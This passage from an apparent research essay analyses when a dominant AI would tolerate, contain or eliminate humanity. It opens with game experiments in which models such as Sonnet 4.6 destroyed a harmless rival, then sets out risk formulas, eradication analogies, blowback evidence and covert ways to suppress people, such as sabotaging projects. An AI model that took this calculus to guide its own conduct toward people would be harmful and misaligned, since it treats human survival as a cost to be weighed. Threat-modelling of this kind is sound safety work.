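| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 usually struck when Alpha would otherwise lose and left Beta alone when Alpha was secure, as the case for containment predicts. When Alpha was certain to win, four of the nine models still destroyed Beta in every run. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 gave a short version of the argument for elimination, reasoning that launching had no extra downside and "eliminates all residual risk".

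The experiment removes almost every reason to hold back. An attack can't backfire, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. In the earlier comparison between guarding people and killing them, this makes q zero, so the decision depends on m, the value that the stronger side places on the weaker side's survival. The launch rates therefore mostly measure whether that value enters a model's reasoning unprompted. In the third version, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its English reasoning included moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

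A model's restraint can also depend on the language it reasons in. Sonnet never launched when the prompts were in Japanese and Alpha was certain to win. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40% to 93%, so quite small changes in a prompt can affect whether the model tolerates a harmless rival.

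In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises as leaders of two rival superpowers, each able to fight back. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It was passive in open-ended games and lost all of them, but it won 75% of the games with a time limit and was willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. An AI with a fixed cut-off date should normally become more tolerant of small threats as the date approaches. In Payne's games, however, the winner was decided at the deadline, so a player who was behind would lose by waiting.

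These models were role-playing, so it is hard to infer what they would do with real power. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The prompt also told them that Alpha's leaders expected to win. A model that launches a strike in a game might never launch a real one. Conversely, a power-seeking model that recognised the test would have good reason to show restraint.

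Thirty runs are also far too few to establish that a model would reliably tolerate a rival. Opus 4.6 never launched when Alpha was certain to win, but a model that launched 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of producing the same result. A researcher would need about 3,000 runs without a launch to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence. A dominant AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding to attack each year would probably do so within 700 years.

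## Background risks that an AI cannot remove

A very unpredictable AI would endanger itself as well as people. Its own mistakes are part of its background risk, b, which includes every danger that would remain if people could never threaten it again. When b is large, a patient AI gains little by removing a small threat, because something else will probably end its rule first.

For an AI that doesn't discount the future, the share of its resources worth giving up to remove a yearly threat from people is s = ε/(b+ε), where ε is the yearly chance that people defeat it and b is the yearly chance that a risk it cannot remove destroys it. If ε is one in a million, s is 99.9% when b is one in a billion, 9% when b is one in 100,000, and 0.1% when b is one in a thousand. In the last case, the AI can expect to last about a thousand years whatever it does about people, and they have only about a 0.1%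 chance of defeating it in that time.

Background risk has exactly the same effect as impatience in the formula, so a perfectly patient AI with a background risk of 3% a year will give up no more for safety than an AI that has no background risk and discounts the future at 3% a year. *High risk, low reward* makes a similar point about human priorities. Someone who opposes large sacrifices for the far future needn't claim that later lives matter less, because a high enough risk of extinction leads to the same conclusion. Tests of an AI's patience could therefore mislead, since an AI that cares equally about every future century might still act short-sightedly if it doesn't expect to survive.

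Thorstad shows how much background risk can raise the cost of saving a year of human life. An earlier study estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If humanity instead faces a 20% risk of extinction each century, mostly from other causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also works for only one century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

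### Natural disasters

The risk from nature is the part of b with the best evidence. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated limits on this risk from the survival of modern humans for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly extinction risk of one in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. With a yearly risk of one in 87,000, they would have had a one-in-ten chance. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-87,000 limit to one in 870,000.

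Only survivors can look back on such a record, which could make the past seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been very high, any species that survived long enough to do science would probably have developed it unusually fast, and so would have only a short history to look back on. In their simplest model of this bias, the one-in-14,000 limit rises to about one in 12,000 at worst. The bias is serious only if it was impossible for a species to develop science much sooner than humans did.

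These figures are upper limits on b, so they give lower limits on s. An AI that faced only the natural risks its makers faced should be willing to give up at least 1.4% of its resources to remove a one-in-a-million threat, and probably at least 8%. The true figure could be far higher. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If only disasters on that scale could destroy the AI, s would be 97%.

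An AI might be tougher or more fragile than the people in this record. It doesn't need harvests, so it could survive the dark years after an asteroid impact if it had nuclear power. But a violent solar storm might wreck its power grids and electronics. Stone Age people would hardly have noticed such a storm, so human survival is no evidence about dangers of that kind.

### Vacuum decay

Some cosmic disasters would destroy an AI no matter how well it had built its machines. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached without warning.

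Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, set an upper limit on the risk without relying on Earth's survival. If such disasters were common, most observers would have appeared early, before a disaster struck their region of space. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. From this, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that these catastrophes strike a given place less than once every 1.1 billion years on average.

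Tegmark and Bostrom also applied their limit to several other dangers, including hostile robots that colonise space. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this reasoning is fundamentally mistaken. Earth's late formation is informative about a danger only if an earlier disaster of that kind in the same region would have prevented observers from ever appearing here. That is true of vacuum decay, but robots would probably colonise planets that already existed rather than wait aeons for a new one to form.

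Direct calculations give a far lower risk of vacuum decay. *Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji, 2018) puts it at about 10^−582 per billion years in a cube of space roughly three billion light years across. The exponent is very uncertain, mainly because physicists don't know the mass of the top quark and the strength of the strong nuclear force precisely enough. But even if all four errors the paper lists raised the rate as far as they could, it would still be only about 10^−30.

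This calculation depends on a theory that nobody has tested at the relevant energies. *False vacuum decay* (2022) explains that unknown physics and the effects of gravity could change the answer. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), 20 experts gave an average 45% chance that our vacuum could decay at all, with individual answers from practically zero to 95%. More than half thought that even if it could decay, no technology could trigger the decay, though a minority thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to.

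Physics experiments could endanger a dominant AI. Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from particle accelerators at no more than one in a trillion, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often than accelerators do. That argument wouldn't apply to an experiment with no natural equivalent. The AI could choose not to run such an experiment, but it couldn't stop a distant civilisation from running one.

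### Other civilisations and the AI's own mistakes

Nobody has measured the chance that a stronger civilisation will arrive and defeat a dominant AI. Astronomers haven't seen one, but this is limited evidence against the risk, because if a civilisation expanded at nearly the speed of light, the light from its first conquests would reach the AI only shortly before its ships did.

The AI's own mistakes may be a greater danger. Humanity's largest risks seem to be ones it created itself. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimates of a one-in-10,000 risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century, and a one-in-six risk from all causes. These are equivalent to annual risks of one in a million, which would make s one half, and about one in 550, which would make s 0.05%. The estimates are one philosopher's judgments about humans, and much of the larger figure comes from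 the danger of AI, so a dominant AI's own risk could be very different.

A dominant AI could destroy itself through a bad experiment or a conflict between its copies. Its goals could also change. Suppose it redesigns itself once a year, with a one-in-100,000 chance each time that the new version has different goals. For the current version, such a change could be almost as bad as losing to a rival, and this risk alone would limit s to 9%. Error-correcting codes can protect the AI's stored goals from random damage, but they won't catch a deliberate change whose effects the AI has misjudged. The AI could stop redesigning itself, but that might give people time to catch up.

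For s to be as low as 0.1%, b has to be about one in a thousand, roughly 14 times the highest natural risk consistent with the human record. Most of that risk would have to come from other civilisations, unknown physics or the AI's own failures, so anyone who expects background risk to make a dominant AI tolerant is relying on guesses about those dangers.

### What people pay when they face several risks

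Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that, under reasonable assumptions, people will pay less to reduce a particular risk of dying when their background risk, the chance of dying from something else, is higher. The effect can be substantial when the background risk is large but is negligible when it is small. Dockins, Maguire and Simon (2006), in *Willingness to Pay for Environmental Health Risk Reductions*, call this a "why bother" effect, since a person who is likely to die of something else may never enjoy the extra safety.

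Surveys suggest that people think this way. DeShazo and Cameron, in *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, asked more than 1,600 people about programmes that would reduce their risk of various illnesses. People had less demand for a programme against one illness if they thought they were at high risk of others.

A high risk of death can also make people willing to pay more for the same reduction in that risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, called this the "dead-anyway" effect and illustrated it with Russian roulette. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber revolver than to remove the only bullet, because with four bullets he will probably die and have no use for the money he saved. If money is useless to the dead and the player values every dollar equally, removing one of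 four bullets is worth a third of his wealth, and removing the only bullet is worth a sixth.

The effect is modest unless the danger is extreme. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculated that when a person's chance of surviving the year falls from 99% to 50%, the rate at which he would pay for small improvements in that chance at most roughly doubles. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that the argument also assumes people can't use insurance to shift money between the outcome where they live and the one where they die. That assumption fits a dominant AI, which would struggle to find anyone able to insure it.

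Dockins and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to how the risks combine. The risks from the bullets are mutually exclusive, because only one chamber can be under the hammer. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt instead assume that a person must survive one danger and then the other, and cares about what he leaves to his heirs.

Suppose a risk-neutral AI owns $1 trillion and faces a single one-in-a-million threat from people and a single 90% chance of destruction from something else.

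- If the two dangers are independent and the AI would have no use for anything after a defeat, it should still pay up to $1 million to remove the threat from people, exactly as it would without the other danger.
- If its resources would keep half their value after a defeat, for example because a surviving copy could use them, it should pay about $91,000. Without the other danger, it would pay $500,000.
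- If the dangers exclude each other, as the bullets do, and defeat would leave it with nothing, it should pay about $10 million.

Even a 90% chance of destruction doesn't make the first AI more tolerant, because the other danger makes safety from people less likely to matter and the money less likely to be useful, and these effects cancel out. The background risk b does lower s, because it recurs every year and so leaves the AI with a shorter future to protect.

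### Several threats that the AI could remove

Some dangers remain in the background only because the AI hasn't dealt with them yet. Martin and Pindyck argue that a society facing many catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert all of them, even if each would be worth averting on its own. One reason is that paying to avert the first leaves the society poorer, which makes the next sacrifice harder to bear.

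A risk-neutral AI has the opposite incentive. Suppose it faces two threats that it can remove and one that it can't, each with a risk of one in a million a year. Removing the first threat is worth a third of its resources. Removing the second is then worth half, because the AI now has a longer future to protect. An AI that tolerated people while it faced bigger threats might therefore stop tolerating them once those threats were gone.

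### An AI with more than it needs

For a risk-neutral AI, b limits the share of its resources that it would give up to remove a threat, but for an AI with CARA preferences, b limits the share of its utility. Suppose an AI with α at 0.01 receives $1 trillion a year and gets utility from each year's income separately. With b at one in a thousand, it will give up at most 0.1% of its utility to remove a one-in-a-million yearly threat. But everything it receives beyond the first $691 a year provides only 0.1% of its utility, so it would give up nearly the whole trillion.

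The AI would keep (1/α) × ln(1 + b/ε) each year. The table compares it with a risk-neutral AI, assuming that neither discounts the future.

| Background risk per year | Most a risk-neutral AI would give up | What the CARA AI would keep each year |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | $691 |
| One in 100,000 | 9% | $240 |
| One in a million | 50% | $69 |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 10 cents |

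Background risk makes the CARA AI slightly less willing to give up resources to remove a small threat, but not enough to make it tolerant. As before, it would in practice keep whatever it needed to defend itself.

Uncertainty about wealth affects this AI differently from a danger to its survival. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found that background financial risks also reduce what people will pay to protect their lives. But if a CARA agent chooses between gambles with fixed stakes, a random gain or loss that it can't influence doesn't affect its choice. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 has equal chances of gaining or losing $500 on an investment. This multiplies the average value of e^(−αx) for every option by about 74, so the order of the options stays the same. Total defeat isn't a fixed stake, so this result doesn't apply when the AI pays to avoid ruin.

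If an attack on people could end the threat permanently but might immediately destroy the AI, both AIs in the table should accept the same chance of destruction, up to the percentage in the second column. An attack with a 1% chance of destroying the AI is a bad idea if b is one in a thousand, however rich or cautious the AI is, but would be well worth the risk if b is one in a billion and the AI places no value on people and has no better way to stop them.

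### Dangers that pass

A large background risk protects people only if it lasts. Suppose the background risk b is one in a thousand a year for the AI's first thousand years in power and one in a billion a year afterwards. The AI has about a 37% chance of surviving the first thousand years, but if it does, it can expect an extremely long future. A risk-neutral AI should therefore give up to 99.9% of its resources to remove the threat from people permanently, compared with 0.1% if b stayed at one in a thousand.

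*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should work hard to survive, but the second is almost certain to die whatever he does and might as well enjoy himself. For the AI, the same change happens as the dangerous period lengthens from 10,000 years, where s is still about 98%, to 20,000 years, where s is 0.3%. The 98% depends on a one-in-22,000 chance of getting through the danger, so an AI that ignored chances below one in 10,000 would give up only about 0.1%.

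Even when the danger is brief, the AI doesn't have to act against people at once. In the example with a thousand dangerous years, people have a 0.1% chance of defeating it during that time, so removing them at the start instead of at the end is worth no more than about 0.1% of its resources. The AI might concentrate on the larger danger first and leave people alone until that danger had passed.

The threat from people could also end by itself. If people have a yearly chance h of dying out from causes that wouldn't harm the AI, s becomes ε/(b+h+ε). At Ord's one-in-six risk per century, s would be about 0.05% even for an AI that faced no other danger. An AI that protected people from disasters would also prolong the threat they pose, so it would need a stronger reason to tolerate them.

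### Dangers that the AI could reduce

A dominant AI could use its wealth to lower b. *High risk, low reward* discusses an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that a rich enough society will spend more and more on safety, because extra consumption adds little to its wellbeing and it has more to lose. Under some assumptions, this drives the risk of extinction towards zero. Thorstad objects that countries leave safety spending to each other, and that new safety technology can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards Earth. The first objection hardly applies to a single AI, which has no other countries to leave the work to, but the second still applies.

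Settling other stars would protect the AI from many natural disasters, since an asteroid impact, for example, would damage only one planet. It would be less useful against a mistake that every copy shared or a change in goals that spread between copies. Distance could still give the other copies years of warning, if they could recognise the problem.

But settlement would also make people on Earth less dangerous to the AI. If the AI doesn't discount the future, s depends only on the ratio of ε to b, so it would stay the same if settling the stars made both risks a thousand times smaller. Distance protects better against a rival on Earth than against most other dangers, so ε might shrink by a larger factor than b, which would give the AI less reason to act against people.

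Growth has the opposite effect, because it makes the far future more valuable. Thorstad describes a model by Christian Tarsney in which a civilisation settles space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. If the value of each year grows with the volume settled, and a rival would take all of it, s rises from 0.1% to about 0.4% when b is one in a thousand, and from 9% to 32% when b is one in 100,000.

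### How much a small share can buy

Even a limit of 0.1% of its resources would leave a dominant AI with far more than it needed to suppress people. That share is a billion times Christiano's upper limit for what an AI would need to use for security.

A large b does more to lower how much the AI has to care about people before it will let them live. Suppose guards reduce the threat from people to one in a billion a year, and the AI doesn't discount the future. By letting people live, the AI would lose about a millionth of its future if b is one in a thousand, and half of it if b is one in a billion. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its future for people's sake would spare them in the first case. In the second, it would kill them if it had a safe way to do so.

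## Diminishing returns and blowback in suppressing the last threats

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the AI can remove a threat, or cut it to some set level, with a fixed amount of effort. In practice, each reduction will probably be harder than the one before, because a single engineer with a good idea is harder to find than a building full of chips. Suppression can also turn harmless people into enemies, so continued attempts to reduce the risk might eventually increase it.

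### When each reduction is harder than the last

Suppose it costs a risk-neutral AI k/ε to hold a one-off threat at probability ε, so that halving the risk doubles the cost. If defeat would cost the AI L, its total expected loss is

k/ε + Lε.

These two terms always multiply to kL, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best level of risk is therefore

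**ε = √(k/L).**

Suppose that holding the risk at one in a million uses up one star, and that each tenfold cut in risk uses up ten times as much. An AI with a million stars to lose should accept a risk of one in a million, using one star for safety and losing another on average to the remaining risk. An AI with 100 million stars should use ten stars and accept a risk of one in ten million. A hundredfold rise in the stakes cuts the tolerated risk only tenfold, and no stakes cut it to zero.

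In this model, an AI at Christiano's upper limits for guarding people (a trillionth of its resources and a one-in-a-billion risk of defeat) is spending too little. If the resources needed rise from there in inverse proportion to the remaining risk (k/ε), the AI should spend about 32 times as much, which would cut the risk to about one in 32 billion. Its total expected loss from letting people live would fall to about a sixteenth of its previous level, so a motive to spare them could be sixteen times weaker and still be enough.

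The square root comes from the assumption that halving the risk takes twice the resources. In the earlier example of independent guards, each extra guard takes the same resources and cuts the risk a thousandfold, so an AI with a hundred times more to lose should cut the risk about a hundredfold. If the guards share a blind spot, the risk can't fall below some minimum, however much the AI has to lose. A real AI might start with guards that are effectively independent and end up limited by a blind spot they share.

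### Removing the last case

The model leaves out that an AI can stop guarding against a threat once it eliminates the source. Public health officials have long had to choose between eliminating a threat and continuing to guard against it. They define eradication as a permanent, deliberate reduction of an infection to zero worldwide, after which "intervention measures are no longer needed" (Caplan and Mamo, 2024, *The challenging concept of eradication*).

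The eradication of smallpox, declared in 1980, shows how much eliminating a threat completely can be worth. According to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, it prevents an estimated 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries and brings benefits of about $1,070 million a year. Industrialised countries save about $350 million of that by no longer vaccinating. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent saving of $350 million a year is worth about $12 billion. At a rate of one in a million, it is worth $350 trillion, so a very patient planner should pay far more to complete eradication.

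The economist Scott Barrett emphasises this saving in his work on eradication. A country that has cut a disease by 99% must keep vaccinating until the last case anywhere in the world is gone. Barrett also describes eradication as a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails can reinfect all the others. A single dominant AI wouldn't have to persuade governments to cooperate, but a threat that survived in one overlooked hiding place could still undo its work.

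Eradication can be cheaper than endless control even when it takes decades. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* compared plans for dealing with river blindness in Africa from 2013 to 2045. The donated medicine and volunteers' time needed would be worth $3.7 billion under continued control and $2.1 billion under eradication.

Polio shows how long it can take to eliminate the last cases of a disease. *Challenges to global measles eradication* notes that the polio campaign was supposed to last 12 years. It began in 1988 and is still going. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the country had recorded ten cases for the year and was preparing to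 vaccinate more than 45 million children in a week. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases of wild polio by late October, twice its total for 2025. In Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), Afghan officials blame the rise on refugees returning from Pakistan.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) gives the campaign's 2026 budget as $786 million, or about $15 million for each of the 52 cases in the two countries. The money also pays for work elsewhere, and without it there would be many more cases, so it isn't necessarily wasted. But the budget shows that the cost of suppressing a threat doesn't have to fall much as the threat shrinks.

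Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox was partly because it paralyses only a small fraction of the people it infects, while smallpox gave nearly everyone an obvious rash. Similarly, an AI would find it easier to detect large computing centres, which use a lot of power, than people who had worked out a better way to build a rival. *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics* warns that the end stages are harder than managers expect because the last pockets of infection are hard to find. It adds that if costs depend on the proportion of infected hosts removed, eradication is effectively impossible, much as in the square-root model.

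The oral polio vaccine has also caused outbreaks, because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread where few people are immune and regain its ability to paralyse. Vaccine-derived virus is now the main polio problem in Africa, where health workers recorded 183 detections in 2026, a third fewer than before (Paul, 2026, *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*). Guards powerful enough to police all of humanity could similarly endanger a dominant AI if they malfunctioned or turned against it.

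A failed attempt to eradicate a disease can be worse than controlling it. *Modelling the health impact and cost-effectiveness of lymphatic filariasis eradication* points out that eradication is all or nothing, so a failed attempt may waste resources. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* reports that eradicating polio was a better choice than controlling it, provided eradication was feasible in a reasonable time. Before trying to eradicate people, an AI would need to know whether it could succeed in a reasonable time, and failure could be fatal to the AI.

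The table extends the example with stars. Here, elimination is assumed to use up one star and carry a one-in-ten-million chance of the AI's own defeat. The figures for containment include the stars used for guards and the average loss from the remaining risk.

| Stars at stake | Loss from containment | Loss from elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 stars | 1.1 stars |
| 100 million | 20 stars | 11 stars |
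| 10 billion | 200 stars | 1,001 stars |

Elimination is better in the first two rows because the AI no longer has to use resources for guarding. Containment is better in the last row because the AI can use its extra wealth to make containment safer, while the attack remains just as dangerous and puts more stars at risk. If the AI could also make the attack safer by preparing for longer, elimination might still be better.

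Elimination would also save less if the AI had to keep its guards anyway. Governments still store smallpox vaccine even though the disease has been eradicated, partly because two laboratories hold samples of the virus. An AI that had killed everyone might still want to check its own copies for faults and watch the sky for other civilisations. If the guards watching people could also do those jobs, eliminating people would save very little on guards, though it would still remove whatever risk people posed.

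### Millions of false alarms

An AI could try to find only the dangerous people instead of guarding or killing everyone. If one person in a million is dangerous, there are 8,000 among eight billion people. A test that caught all 8,000 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless people would flag about eight million harmless people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, because only about 8,000 harmless people would fail both. But real tests also miss dangerous people. If each test catches 99% of them and the AI acts only against people who fail both, it will miss about 160 of the 8,000 dangerous people. Acting against anyone who fails either test would miss fewer than one on average, but it would flag 16 million harmless people. The tests' mistakes might also not be independent,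 since someone clever enough to fool one test might have prepared for both.

False alarms matter much less if the AI responds by watching the people it flags more closely. An AI with a star's worth of energy could easily supply eight million extra guards, and the people under suspicion might never notice. If the AI kills everyone it flags, the mistakes are permanent and other people will probably find out. Even an AI that places no value on people, and so doesn't mind the deaths, might be concerned about how the survivors react.

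Suppose that each person the AI kills has ten close friends or relatives, and that one in a thousand of them becomes dangerous as a result. With the first test, the AI kills about eight million people and creates about 80,000 new enemies, ten times as many as it set out to remove. If it kills only those who fail both of the 99% tests, it kills about 16,000 people and creates about 160 new enemies. The tests also miss 160 of the original dangerous people, so about 320 dangerous people remain, 4% of the original number. The same policy can therefore make the AI far safer or far less safe, depending on how well it identifies dangerous people.

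### More effort, more enemies

*Blowback* means new threats created by the effort to suppress old ones. In a simple model, the original threat falls as a/x and new threats grow as bx, where x is the AI's suppression effort and a and b are positive constants. Total risk, a/x + bx, is lowest at x = √(a/b).

If a is four in a million and b is one in a million, the total risk is five in a million at an effort of 1, four in a million at 2, five in a million at 4, and 8.5 in a million at 8. Increasing effort beyond 2 makes the AI less safe, even if the extra effort uses no resources.

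The stakes don't appear in this formula. An AI with trillions of stars to lose should stop at the same point as an AI with one, because neither gains anything by increasing its own risk. The same goes for an AI with CARA preferences that would give up nearly everything it owned to be safer. Blowback can therefore restrain AIs that wouldn't hold back to save resources. But the model assumes that more suppression always creates more enemies, and the evidence from human wars is mixed.

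### Bombing in Vietnam

It is hard to tell whether violence creates rebels, because armies attack places where rebels are already active. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem in studying American bombing in the Vietnam War. A US military computer program combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5 for each hamlet. The program rounded the score to a whole number, which planners used in choosing where to bomb. A hamlet just below a rounding threshold was much more likely to be a target than a nearly identical one just above it.

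Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the thresholds and found that bombing strengthened the communist insurgency. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the average chance was 38%. It also raised the chance of an insurgent attack by 9 percentage points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 percentage points. The effects didn't appear in 1969, when the military calculated the scores in a trial but didn't send them to planners.

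Bombing also made further bombing more likely, because it made a hamlet less secure and so lowered its next score. An AI that measured danger by people's hostility could fall into the same loop, treating the hostility it had caused as a reason for harsher measures.

Milder methods seem to have worked better. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the border between a military region run by the marines and one run by the army. The marines placed soldiers in villages and ran development programmes, while the army relied on overwhelming firepower. The marines' side had fewer insurgent attacks, and people there thought better of the United States, though the two services may have differed in other ways.

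### Shelling in Chechnya

Evidence from the Second Chechen War points the other way. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied Russian artillery fire between 2000 and 2005. Much of it was close to random. One base had a doctrine of firing at unpredictable times to disrupt the rebels' movements, and soldiers at another often fired by accident or when drunk. Lyall matched the villages hit in 159 artillery strikes with similar villages that were not shelled at the time, and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

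The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference, a 24% reduction, to the shelling. Strikes that killed people didn't provoke more attacks than strikes that killed nobody.

Ninety days is a short time to judge blowback. Someone who lost a brother might join the rebels a year later, or attack Russians somewhere else. Lyall argues that attacks probably didn't shift much to other places, because most rebel groups operated near their own villages. Dell and Querubin mention research that found civilian deaths led to more insurgent violence over six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but didn't find this pattern in Iraq.

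*Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov, 2022) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that repression provokes rebels up to a point and suppresses them beyond it. Using monthly data from Chechnya's districts between 2000 and 2012, Zhukov estimated that a month without government operations was followed by fewer than one rebel attack, a month with 100 operations by 18, and a month with 250 operations by fewer than one again. He found the same rise and fall in 60% to 96% of conflicts across 71 other countries, depending on the dataset and method.

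The falling half of the curve rests on much less evidence than the rising half. The average district had 17 government operations a month, and very few had close to 250. One of Zhukov's two models estimates that rebel attacks climb to 297 a month before collapsing at 187 operations, but no district ever had more than 64 attacks in a month. Governments that used extreme force may also have been fighting rebels who were about to lose anyway.

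Zhukov's explanation still matters for a dominant AI. He writes that "violence is a substitute for information," meaning that a government that can't identify its enemies has to hurt many people to deter a few. Governments with many secret police agencies reached the turning point at about 5.7 standard deviations above their average level of violence, compared with 11.5 for the rest. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant of South Vietnam and still didn't reach that point, probably in part because its forces often couldn't tell insurgents from farmers. Dell and Querubin note that their results don't show what nuclear weapons would have done.

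### Would a dominant AI face blowback?

Blowback can occur only if survivors are able to act. Farmers in Vietnam could join a guerrilla squad because the Americans couldn't watch every village, and the squad could get weapons. An AI with several guards for every person could see a group forming and stop it before it obtained any chips. Grief and anger might be widespread without endangering the AI. On Zhukov's account, an AI that well informed would need hardly any violence to deter people, so it would have little reason to use more.

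The AI could also suppress people in ways that caused little anger, since people who don't know they have been suppressed have no reason to take revenge. For example, it could make a secret project fail through what looked like faulty hardware, or give the project's engineers better-paid work elsewhere.

An AI that killed everyone would remove human blowback completely, but one that killed nearly everyone could end up with more enemies than it started with. If every survivor became an enemy, the AI would have to kill all but one person in a million just to get back to the 8,000 people who were dangerous before the attack. Killing 99.99% would leave 800,000 enemies. They might be much less capable than before, since it is hard to build a rival AI without power stations or chip factories, but some would have learned to hide during the war.

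This makes a half-finished attack the most dangerous outcome for the AI. The prospect of an attack could also push people to finish a rival, just as critics of air strikes on nuclear programmes worry that an attack convinces the target it needs the bomb. An AI would avoid this if it could strike everywhere at once, without warning, but might not if it had to prepare for years in view of people.

Suppression could also backfire if the AI still needed human workers, because frightened workers could sabotage its mines and power stations or leave. People would lose this leverage once robots could do all the work.

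Other AIs would be harder to ignore. If the dominant AI is a group, its weaker members would see how it treated anyone who might one day threaten it. If one of them tried to overthrow it, the chance of success would probably be more than one in a million. If the AI kills people for posing a risk that small, its subordinates have reason to expect the same treatment, as happened to the secret police chiefs who ran Stalin's purges and were then executed. If the AI has ten million subordinates and the killing raises each one's chance of overthrowing it by one in a trillion, the added risk is one in 100,000, ten times the threat that the killing removed.

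Harsh treatment might instead frighten these subordinates into obedience, as the shelling seems to have done in Chechnya. Their response probably depends on whether they can defend themselves and whether obedience would keep them safe. If the AI destroys people for what they might do later, regardless of how they behave now, obeying it offers little protection.

Exact copies with the same goals wouldn't fear each other, since each would want the others to succeed even at its own expense. But copies that worked on different problems for centuries might develop different goals, and copies that cared about their own survival would have reason to fear each other from the start. An AI that expected this could make a habit of tolerating weak rivals, so that its copies could trust it to tolerate them too. The habit would help the AI only if the copies could see it and believed it would last.

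Killing everyone also wouldn't remove the risk that a stronger civilisation would punish the AI for how it had treated people, and it would leave no witnesses who could say that the AI had treated them well.

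## Preventive wars and the one percent doctrine

Governments face a choice like the dominant AI's whenever a weaker rival seems likely to become dangerous. A state starts a *preventive war* to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, but attacks *pre-emptively* when it thinks the other side is about to strike. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) gives an Israeli example of each. In 1967, Israel pre-empted an invasion by attacking Egyptian troops massing in the Sinai. In 1981, it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor because it feared Iraq would have nuclear weapons years later. An AI that attacked people because they might one day build a rival would be starting a preventive war.

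### Better now than later

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy traced the preventive motive to leaders' belief that their state is losing ground to a rising rival and their fear of the consequences. The motive should be stronger if they expect a fast decline, a large disadvantage afterwards and a war sooner or later. In *Preventive War* (2011), Levy summed up the logic as "better now than later". He wrote that leaders worry more about a permanent shift in power than a temporary one, and have less reason to attack if they can find allies or build up their own forces. Military Strategy Magazine notes that declining states have usually bought more weapons and conscripted more soldiers instead. Levy couldn't think of any war that the preventive motive alone had been enough to cause.

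A dominant AI might not have this motive in its usual form, because it could be pulling further ahead of people every year. But a rival can alarm a stronger power without overtaking it. Levy thinks limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they take the rival across an important threshold, and his clearest example is getting nuclear weapons. People who built a superintelligent rival to the AI would cross such a threshold, possibly with little warning.

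According to Levy, a limited strike makes sense only if it is likely to work, the rival's response is bearable, and the rival can't rebuild within a few years. He also quotes Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

### The American nuclear monopoly

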